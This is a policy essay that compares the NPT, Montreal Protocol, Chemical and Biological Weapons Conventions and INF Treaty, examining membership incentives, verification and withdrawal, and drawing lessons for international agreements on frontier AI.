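CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from a Washington think tank, reports a count of 13 statistical studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have ever built a bomb, and governments hide when their programmes begin and end, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a result. The article also points out that some countries joined because they never wanted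 the bomb, some wanted it but gave in to pressure, and some later came under leaders who regretted joining. Researchers cannot separate these groups in the data, because every government has a reason to claim that it never wanted the bomb.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to get around this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. CSIS reports that they put the chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in any one year at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

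Matching can correct only for what researchers can measure, and a government that privately wants a bomb will try to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, but a smaller one could still account for part of the gap. Governments that secretly want weapons are presumably more likely to stay out of the treaty, so it probably restrained some states, but fewer than the two percentages imply.

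CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only one country withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years, and that none succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. Those who credit the treaty with this record argue that inspections reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing and make cheating less attractive. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) adds that states also learn from the record itself, becoming more likely to comply as years pass with few violations and more likely to cheat if they see evidence of widespread cheating. The book finds this pattern in Japan's past deliberations about nuclear weapons and in data on weapons programmes among members. If it is right, even one or two serious violations could weaken other members' compliance.

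### North Korea leaves and Iran considers it

North Korea did not accept full inspections until 1992, seven years after it joined, and inspectors soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it was leaving. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), it claimed that it had already given the required notice. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, reported North Korea to the Security Council the next month. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

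The board could do little more than report. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that neither the NPT nor the IAEA was designed to enforce anything or has the powers to do so. Punishment is up to individual governments and the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

Iran was still a party to the treaty in late November 2026, but the IAEA could no longer verify most of its nuclear activity. Before June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, to around 90%. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel began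 bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. An agreement in September 2025 to restore inspections lasted about ten weeks before Iran declared it over. This chronology comes from an IAEA report printed in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

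The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) also reports a June 2026 finding of non-compliance, over Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto a resolution, so the council will probably not act. By November the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, though this does not show that Iran is building a bomb. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA calls safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", while the United States, Britain, France and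 Germany say that no technical reason prevents it.

In Iran, 130 lawmakers have called for withdrawal from the treaty. According to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, they argue that safeguards did not protect Iran's nuclear sites from attack, that inspections helped its enemies choose targets, and that Iran never received the peaceful benefits in Article IV. Iran's critics would answer that it brought much of this on itself. Even so, the complaints concern incentives to participate, because the lawmakers are arguing that membership provides no benefit that a state outside the treaty would lack.

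Iran's foreign ministry said in late November that the government had not decided to leave the treaty and would keep its obligations while it remained a member, according to Profile's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (2026). Membership still gives Iran a legal argument for enriching uranium. Notice of withdrawal might also look like a decision to build a bomb and provoke another attack, so the threat to leave may be more useful to Iran than leaving.

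The dispute also contributed to the failure of the 2026 Review Conference, one of the meetings that members hold about every five years to assess the treaty. It ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed final document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American delegates insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Geo News reports that negotiators had already cut from the draft an expression of concern about North Korea's programme and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals. The treaty remains in force, and no other member has followed North Korea in withdrawing.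 But the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed "something like an IAEA" for the most capable AI projects. The next month, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the British institute Chatham House published *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Much of the disagreement is about whether the conditions that made the NPT possible also exist for AI.

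A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure. Supporters of the analogy compare these materials to advanced AI chips, which few companies can make and which frontier developers use by the thousand in data centres that are hard to hide. Proposals for an "NPT for chips" rest on this comparison. Critics reply that training a model requires chips, but the finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Better training methods can also reduce how many chips a developer needs. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment as a percentage, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. AI therefore only partly meets the condition of needing a scarce, measurable input, and perhaps only for a while.

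The NPT was also an unequal bargain, but most states could accept it because a country without a bomb can still have all the nuclear electricity it wants. Leading AI powers could similarly offer other states chips and models for permitted uses, but a country that gave up the most capable AI might fall behind in medicine, industry and defence, so it would probably want much more in return. Every government in 1968 also knew what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima, whereas experts still dispute whether AI could cause extinction. Even with that shared knowledge of nuclear weapons, France and China took more than twenty years to join the NPT.

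The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the NPT because it protected their lead and let them keep their weapons. The United States and China might find a similar shared interest in keeping dangerous AI away from everyone else. An agreement based on that interest would help if the main danger is misuse by terrorists or smaller states. If the main danger is loss of control, it probably lies in the leading powers' own laboratories, and a treaty on the NPT's model would let them continue their work. They would have to restrain themselves as well, which is what Article VI of the NPT was supposed to achieve for nuclear weapons.

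## Treaties that restrict trade with outsiders: ozone and chemical weapons

Most countries had already joined the NPT by 1992, when the main nuclear suppliers began to insist on full inspections for outsiders. The treaties on the ozone layer and on chemical weapons, by contrast, restricted trade with outsiders from the start. Supporters of such restrictions often cite these two treaties, because every state has joined the ozone treaty and all but four have joined the chemical weapons treaty. The ozone treaty is good evidence that trade restrictions can persuade some states to join. The chemical weapons treaty is weaker evidence, because the states that most wanted chemical weapons could do without the trade.

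### What the ozone treaty required

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone shields the earth from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so a country outside a treaty could undo the work of its members.

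Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. According to OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members promised to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze production and consumption of three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Members later replaced the cuts with a complete phase-out, and rich countries had to give up nearly all CFCs by the end of 1995.

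The treaty's unusual minimum participation clause, as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required at least 11 ratifications from members that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. This weighting prevented 11 countries that hardly used CFCs from bringing the treaty into force alone, but it also gave the biggest users much power. Among the twenty economies in the OECD's figures, the United States and the European Community together made up about 62% of 1986 consumption, or about 73% with Japan, so the treaty could hardly have started if either the United States or the Community had stayed out.

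The Montreal Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date allowed, with 29 states and the European Economic Community as members. Countries that joined later had to immediately meet all the obligations then in force, so they could not gain extra time by waiting.

### How Article 4 treated outsiders

Article 4 required members to stop importing CFCs and halons from outsiders by January 1990. The 1987 wording, in UNEP's *Article 4*, was milder on exports, requiring only developing-country members to stop selling to outsiders, and not until 1993.

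Rich members could still sell to outsiders, but from 1993 they would no longer be able to subtract those exports when calculating their consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A member that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 to an outsider would count as consuming 80 tonnes before 1993 and 100 tonnes afterwards. An exporter could therefore make its own target easier to meet by persuading its customers to join. In 1990 members went further and agreed to ban all exports of these chemicals to outsiders from 1993.

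The rule also covered goods containing the chemicals. Members drew up a list that included refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers, and had to stop importing these from outsiders by May 1993 unless they had objected to the list. The treaty also required members to consider restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them. This could have covered products ranging from frozen food to any electronic device whose circuit boards had been cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 an expert panel advised against it, because CFCs used in manufacturing would often leave no detectable trace and the cost of testing would far outweigh the benefit. Members dropped the idea, but exporters had spent six years unable to be sure that they would.

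A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by obeying the treaty's limits and reporting its data, if the members agreed that it had done so. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* appears alongside a separate decision on whether this exemption applied to Colombia. The exemption made the restrictions easier to defend as a way to protect the ozone layer rather than punish countries for refusing to sign. The OECD found no formal trade dispute over the restrictions in the treaty's first decade.

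### Time and money for poorer countries

Developing countries had done little to cause the problem, and many expected to need far more refrigerators. The treaty let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. Rich members could slightly exceed their own production limits to supply these countries in the meantime.

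This was not enough for India and China, which had nearly 40% of the world's population and made clear they would join only if they received adequate financial help. In London in 1990, members created what became the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching away from the chemicals. Rich members contribute according to the United Nations scale of assessments. The fund's budget for 1991 to 1993 was $160 million, plus another $80 million for the accession of India and China. The next two three-year budgets were $510 million and $540 million.

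The amended *Montreal Protocol* (1987) states that developing countries' ability to carry out their obligations will depend on financial help and the transfer of technology. A country that cannot comply because the help has not arrived may notify the other members, who then suspend the usual procedure against it until they meet. However, the OECD reports that some countries quickly acquired new capacity to make ozone-depleting chemicals so that they could claim more compensation for closing it.

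### The path to universal membership

About 50 parties had joined by late 1989. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's list includes about twenty developing countries, among them Egypt, Nigeria, Malaysia and Venezuela, although the OECD says that very few besides Mexico joined before the London meeting. Most of these countries used little of the chemicals and could expect the ten-year delay, so joining required little of them at first. Most of the large developing countries whose future consumption worried other countries had not yet joined.

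China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, and South Korea and India joined in 1992. By September 1997 the treaty had 163 parties. The 24 countries still outside had a combined population of about 120 million, and none was a significant producer or consumer of ozone-depleting substances. Most were newly formed or at war. Timor-Leste ratified the treaty on 16 September 2009, bringing the total to 196 and making it the first environmental agreement with universal participation, according to UNEP's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009).

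States joined the later amendments more slowly than the original treaty. An amendment that adds a chemical binds only the states that ratify it, and the others count as outsiders for trade in that chemical. In 1997, when 163 parties had ratified the original treaty, only 116 had ratified the 1990 London Amendment and 72 the 1992 Copenhagen Amendment. By October 2009, the totals for the two amendments had risen to 193 and 190, according to UNEP's *Decision XXI/1*. States had less time to ratify the amendments, but the delay also suggests that they feel less pressure to join when they are outsiders for one chemical rather than for all of them.

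### Did the trade rule do the work?

Barrett thinks the treaty's design made a large difference. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), he argues that the fund ensured that developing countries lost nothing by joining, while the threat of trade restrictions ensured that every country would lose by staying out. He adds that members never had to impose the restrictions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the import ban of January 1990, which took effect while China, India and South Korea were still outside the treaty. It better fits the years after 1992, when hardly any important outsiders were left.

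South Korea is the clearest case of a country that joined because of trade. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to cost much more than any payment from the fund would cover. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. Much of what it had feared never happened, because members decided a year later not to restrict goods made with CFCs. They might never have been able to impose those restrictions.

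India had planned to expand its use of CFCs but joined the treaty because the market open to it was shrinking and members had promised to help pay for the phase-out, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The OECD thinks the money was decisive for large countries like India and China, which could make the chemicals themselves, and that their joining then made the trade rule much stronger for everyone else. Each new member shrank the market outside the treaty, which pushed the treaty past its tipping point.

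Neither trade nor money explains why the United States wanted the treaty. It had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before any other country had promised anything in return. American regulators later estimated that the benefits from fewer fatal skin cancers alone would far exceed the cost of complying, according to Resources for the Future's *The successful international response to stratospheric ozone depletion*. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that acting alone was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States, which based its support on a comparison of domestic costs and benefits. Britain was more reluctant. According to Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein attributes this to a difference in how the two countries saw those costs and benefits.

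Economists have also tried to test whether countries cut their emissions by more than self-interest would explain. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that countries' cuts before the treaty took effect were almost directly proportional to national income, as their theory predicted if each country was acting in its own interest. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, objected that much of their emissions data consisted of estimates that showed larger cuts than countries reported to the United Nations. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had only those estimates. Even if they are right, their finding covers only the modest early cuts, so it can't show that China or South Korea would have given up CFCs without a treaty.

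Barrett concedes that the starting conditions were "unusually favorable". The damage was substantial, every country suffered from it, and substitutes cost little. But the low cost of substitutes was partly a result of the treaty. In 1987, the industries that used CFCs all argued that no acceptable and affordable alternative existed. DuPont, the largest American producer, had said in October 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years if it had the right incentives. The treaty provided that incentive by closing the old market. Some electronics companies then found that they could save money by cleaning circuit boards with water or redesigning them to need no cleaning.

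The United States would probably have cut its use of CFCs without any trade rule, and China and India would probably have stayed out without the fund. The rule mattered most to smaller countries whose exporters needed access to the members' markets. It also reassured companies in member countries that foreign rivals could not take over the business they gave up, which made it easier to win domestic support for the treaty.

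### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects military sites and civilian chemical plants.

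Members can't simply ban every chemical that could help to make a weapon, because industry needs many of them. The convention therefore sorts the most important into three lists, called schedules, and treats trade in each differently:

| Schedule | Typical chemicals | Trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX and other agents with few peaceful uses | Banned from the start |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes but also to make mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
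| 3 | Phosgene, used in large quantities to make plastics | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use |

This restriction is much narrower than the one in the ozone treaty. It covers only the chemicals themselves, whereas Article 4 also threatened trade in refrigerators and cars. Under the convention, members had to consider stricter limits on Schedule 3 chemicals after five years, but they have never agreed on a ban, so an outsider can still buy the chemicals that its ordinary industry needs most.

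### Why chemical companies wanted their government to join

The restriction on Schedule 2 chemicals influenced the debate in the United States. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the country's industrial chemicals, estimated that companies could lose up to $600 million a year in export sales if the United States stayed out of the treaty. This was only about 1% of American chemical exports, but companies also feared that foreign customers would see American suppliers as unreliable, and they did not want the public to associate their industry with poison gas. The treaty would require most of them to do little more than fill in declarations.

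The industry had worked on the treaty for more than a decade before the vote. It advised negotiators, took part in trial inspections, and helped shape rules that let inspectors look for weapons without learning trade secrets. In 1997 its representatives told senators that they could accept the inspections. Opponents, including Senator Jesse Helms and several former defence secretaries, argued that inspectors would miss secret production and that the most dangerous states would not join.

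The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, so it would have failed if eight of those senators had switched to voting no. Industry support alone had not been enough. The same association had backed the treaty in September 1996, but the treaty's supporters withdrew it from a vote because they expected to lose. By April, President Clinton had negotiated with the Republican leadership, and the former Republican presidential candidate Bob Dole had decided to support the treaty. In exchange, Congress limited inspections. American law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

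American CFC producers had lobbied for an ozone treaty for similar reasons. In 1986 their industry alliance backed international limits when it faced the prospect of stricter rules at home that would not apply to European competitors. Barrett notes that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Chemical companies had nothing comparable to gain from the weapons convention and mostly wanted to keep their existing customers. Both groups supported a treaty to protect their business, and neither had to give up its main source of income.

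### Syria joins under threat, and four states stay out

Syria stayed outside the convention for sixteen years. It saw its chemical weapons as a counterweight to Israel's military strength, including its nuclear weapons, and the trade restrictions did not persuade it to join. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed many hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and threatened air strikes. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria submitted its accession to the convention on 14 September, the day the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a plan to remove the weapons.

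Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried the last of it out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war. This was an achievement, but Syria had little choice about joining, since it agreed in order to avoid an attack. That motive also affected how well it complied, because it could hope to satisfy its critics by giving up only part of its arsenal.

In 2025 the convention had 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had never signed it, and Israel had signed in 1993 but not ratified. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, is not suspected of having chemical weapons. Egypt refuses to join while Israel stays outside the NPT, so it treats its absence as leverage. South Korea's government believes that North Korea holds thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. Losing access to some Schedule 2 chemicals matters much less to Egypt and North Korea than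 their military position, and both are already under other arms restrictions.

### What happens when a member breaks the rules

Members of the ozone treaty decided early on that they would usually help a country that failed to comply. A committee drawn from ten member countries examines each case and recommends a solution to a meeting of all the members. A country can report itself, and several did in the 1990s. Russia, Latvia and Lithuania were missing their deadlines after the Soviet economy collapsed. Members recommended international aid for the phase-out, and Russia agreed to limit its exports of the chemicals to developing-country members and its former Soviet neighbours.

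Smuggling was harder to deal with. Developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and smugglers could pass off new CFCs as recycled, which helped illegal trade reach an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s. In 1997 members agreed to set up licensing systems for imports and exports, but rejected a proposal to ban trade with any member that failed to set one up. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, which they could detect by measuring the chemical in the air far from the factories that made it. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China, which had long been a member, closed down illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

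A joint United Nations and OPCW investigation found Syria's government responsible for using sarin on its own people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, more than three years after it had joined the weapons convention. Russia vetoed a renewal of the investigation later that year. In April 2021, after OPCW investigators had attributed further attacks to Syrian forces, the convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. In 2023 they recommended that states stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, but none has ever done so, including over Syria.

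Barrett's argument that a punishment for outsiders will also deter cheats depends on members treating cheats like outsiders. Neither treaty makes this automatic. The ozone treaty's members had good reason to be lenient, because cutting off a country's trade would not help it find the money to replace its factories. Leniency is much harder to justify toward a state that conceals and uses chemical weapons. Yet Syria kept its access to trade for years after its violations became known, while outsiders with no proven violations faced tighter formal restrictions.

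### When restricting trade can bring outsiders in

A trade rule works only if outsiders want something that members can withhold. In the late 1980s, members of the ozone treaty controlled most of the world's CFC production and, more importantly, the richest markets for goods that used CFCs. South Korea could make its own CFCs but could not replace its American and European customers. Members of the chemical weapons convention withhold a short list of chemicals that many countries barely use. Egypt's textile factories can buy most of what they need without Egypt joining the convention.

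Members also need to control the supply long enough for outsiders to join. CFCs are fairly easy to make, so an export ban alone might only have encouraged India and China to build more factories. Paying them to join was quicker, and probably cheaper than letting them supply the remaining outsiders.

A country has to lose more by staying out of a treaty than by complying with it before it will join, and negotiators can change both losses. The ozone treaty increased the loss from staying out through Article 4 and made complying easier through the grace period and the fund. Complying with the weapons convention is easy for a country with no chemical weapons and very hard for one that believes its survival depends on them. A penalty large enough to persuade the first kind of country may hardly affect the second.

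Finally, members have to accept the sales they lose. Accepting the loss was unusually easy with CFCs, because producers were already going to stop making them. Governments that reserved advanced AI chips for members of an agreement would be asking their companies to give up part of a growing market.

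## Cheating and leaving: the Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 members but no inspectors, whereas members of the chemical weapons treaty had investigators to send when Syria broke it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had two main members, the United States and the Soviet Union, and each let the other's inspectors live at the gates of a missile plant. The Soviet Union belonged to both treaties for a few years, during which it broke the BWC on an enormous scale while destroying 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty in front of American inspectors.

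### A secret programme inside the treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. It bans developing, making or keeping germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. Members exchange information only through voluntary yearly declarations, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

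President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, when a single plant in Arkansas could make 650 tons of agent a month. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up these weapons, and thought the Biological Weapons Convention worthless. In 1973 and 1974, after signing it, they set up an organisation later known as Biopreparat to develop biological weapons under the cover of civilian biotechnology.

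Davis estimates that Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 people in military facilities. Other estimates put Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 to 40,000. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of biological agents, mainly those that cause diseases such as plague, smallpox and anthrax.

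These figures are uncertain because the official documents are still classified. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), most of what outsiders know comes from scientists who defected or talked later, and even the managers among them had no access to the highest-level decisions. But the programme certainly existed, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had violated the treaty. Senior Russian officials have since gone back to calling it defensive.

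Other governments had an early clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and no other member of the convention had the right to inspect the site. The programme's real size emerged only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. By then the violation had lasted more than fifteen years, and *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts its full length at nearly two decades. The programme's historians, quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, say no outsider knows what three Russian military facilities have done since 1992.

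As a member of the BWC, the Soviet Union was in practice as free to develop biological weapons as a country outside the treaty, but it avoided the penalty for staying out. Joining required it to give up almost nothing, so other states could learn very little about its intentions from its membership.

The lack of inspection also hurt the United States, which had ended its programme but could not prove it. FAS reports that an American deception campaign may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the American programme was continuing, and that this belief helped to drive the Soviet programme. The treaty still provides no inspection that could clear an accused state. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of breaking the BWC through more than 300 laboratories abroad. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that he offered no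 documents.

### Half a century without inspectors

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have added legally binding checks. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and most secure laboratories, and allowed visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters replied that under the protocol a cheat would at least have to tell more lies to more people and keep them consistent.

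Iraq had shown during the 1990s that both sides had a point. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors there had far stronger powers than the protocol would have given anyone. Yet Iraq, which had used equipment from vaccine plants to fit out a factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin, hid the factory's purpose from them for four years. In 1999 Davis wrote that the inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had given up its programme. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, which the inspectors had been unable to establish.

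Negotiations on verification did not resume until 2022, when members set up a working group that decides by consensus. The group missed its first target for a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By late August 2026, delegates had provisionally accepted 93.5% of the text, but the rest includes some of the oldest disputes. For example, importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological materials and equipment, while exporters want to decide alone whether to sell. Members have argued for decades about access to technology, which is one of the few material benefits the BWC offers.

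Even if members of the working group agree on its whole report, the Biological Weapons Convention will still have no inspectors. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a plan to pass verification to another working group, and delegates dispute whether anything that group discusses could be legally binding. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". Eleven months earlier, President Trump had promised the UN "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025)). Members scheduled the current working group's last five days for 7–11 December 2026, before a full review of the treaty in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference,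 warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)).

### Counting missiles

The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

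The United States and the Soviet Union began by exchanging lists of every missile, launcher and support site covered by the INF Treaty. In the summer of 1988 inspectors visited the listed sites and counted the missiles and launchers. They watched the other side burn, crush or blow up its missiles, and came back to confirm that each site had closed. They could also make surprise visits, twenty a year at first and later ten. Once the inspectors named a site, the host had nine hours to get them there.

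Up to thirty inspectors from each side also lived beside a missile plant in the other's country, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The plant at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted intercontinental missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors therefore measured the vehicles leaving the plant and could X-ray missile canisters.

The INF Treaty had no end date, but it provided for only thirteen years of inspections, which ended in May 2001. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American intelligence officials said they thought Russia had fired the 9M729 a long distance from a fixed launcher and a short distance from a mobile one.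 By their account, each test looked permissible alone, but together they showed that the missile could fly long distances and be fired from a mobile launcher.

Russia replied that the missile could not reach 500 kilometres, and put one on display in January 2019. American officials refused to attend, because looking at the outside of a missile does not reveal its range. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which Washington denied. The treaty had a commission where the two sides could discuss such disputes, but it gave no one the power to rule on them.

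NATO governments backed the American finding, but five years of accusations did not persuade Russia to give up the missile. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and it left the treaty on 2 August. Its formal reason was the Russian violation, but many in Washington also wanted to leave because China, which was not a party to the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

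Inspection worked well for what it covered. The alleged cheating came later and involved a new missile. The United States detected the alleged cheating through its own intelligence, but that was not enough to stop it.

### Is AI training more like a missile or a laboratory?

The missiles banned by the INF Treaty are large, have no civilian use and come from a small number of factories. The treaty allowed none, so a single one in the wrong place was a violation. The BWC bans a purpose rather than an object, which makes violations harder to identify. The same fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, defensive research needs dangerous germs, and a cheat can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a small sample. Even a large program can be hard to detect, as Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. According to Davis, its leaders expected arms control to become more intrusive,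 so they worked on small, mobile production plants that inspectors would not find.

AI training is arguably comparable to missiles because the largest training runs now need huge data centres. A treaty could cap the computing power used in any one run, and inspectors could try to measure that power, much as they once counted launchers.

One argument for comparing data centers to laboratories is that the same chips can train a banned model or run a permitted service, and an inspector who sees them working cannot tell which they are doing. Companies would also fear that inspections would expose their secrets, as drug makers did in 2001. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* concedes another weakness of a cap on computing, which is that capabilities would keep rising under it as data and training methods improve. According to the paper, limits on what a system can do, such as copying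 itself or carrying out serious cyberattacks, would be desirable, but nobody has yet defined them in a way that a developer could not get around.

For inspectors, frontier AI training is for now more like missile building than laboratory work, provided that the treaty limits the amount of computing. That will probably change as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, and a strict cap would give them a strong reason to learn faster. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to tighten its limits, or inspectors could accurately confirm compliance with a cap that no longer prevented dangerous training.

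### What a member takes with it when it leaves

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which Lennart Finke presented at a machine-learning workshop in July 2026, found no earlier treaty with criteria for ending the whole agreement, though some have a fixed term. The terms on which a single member could leave the main treaties it surveys, with the INF Treaty added, are:

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used it |
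|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan, which ended it for everyone in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody |
| START (nuclear arms reductions) | 6 months | Nobody |
| Ozone treaties | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
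| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2019 |

No state has left the BWC, but this is weak evidence that the treaty works. A government that wants biological weapons can build them in secret while remaining a member, whereas leaving would reveal its plans.

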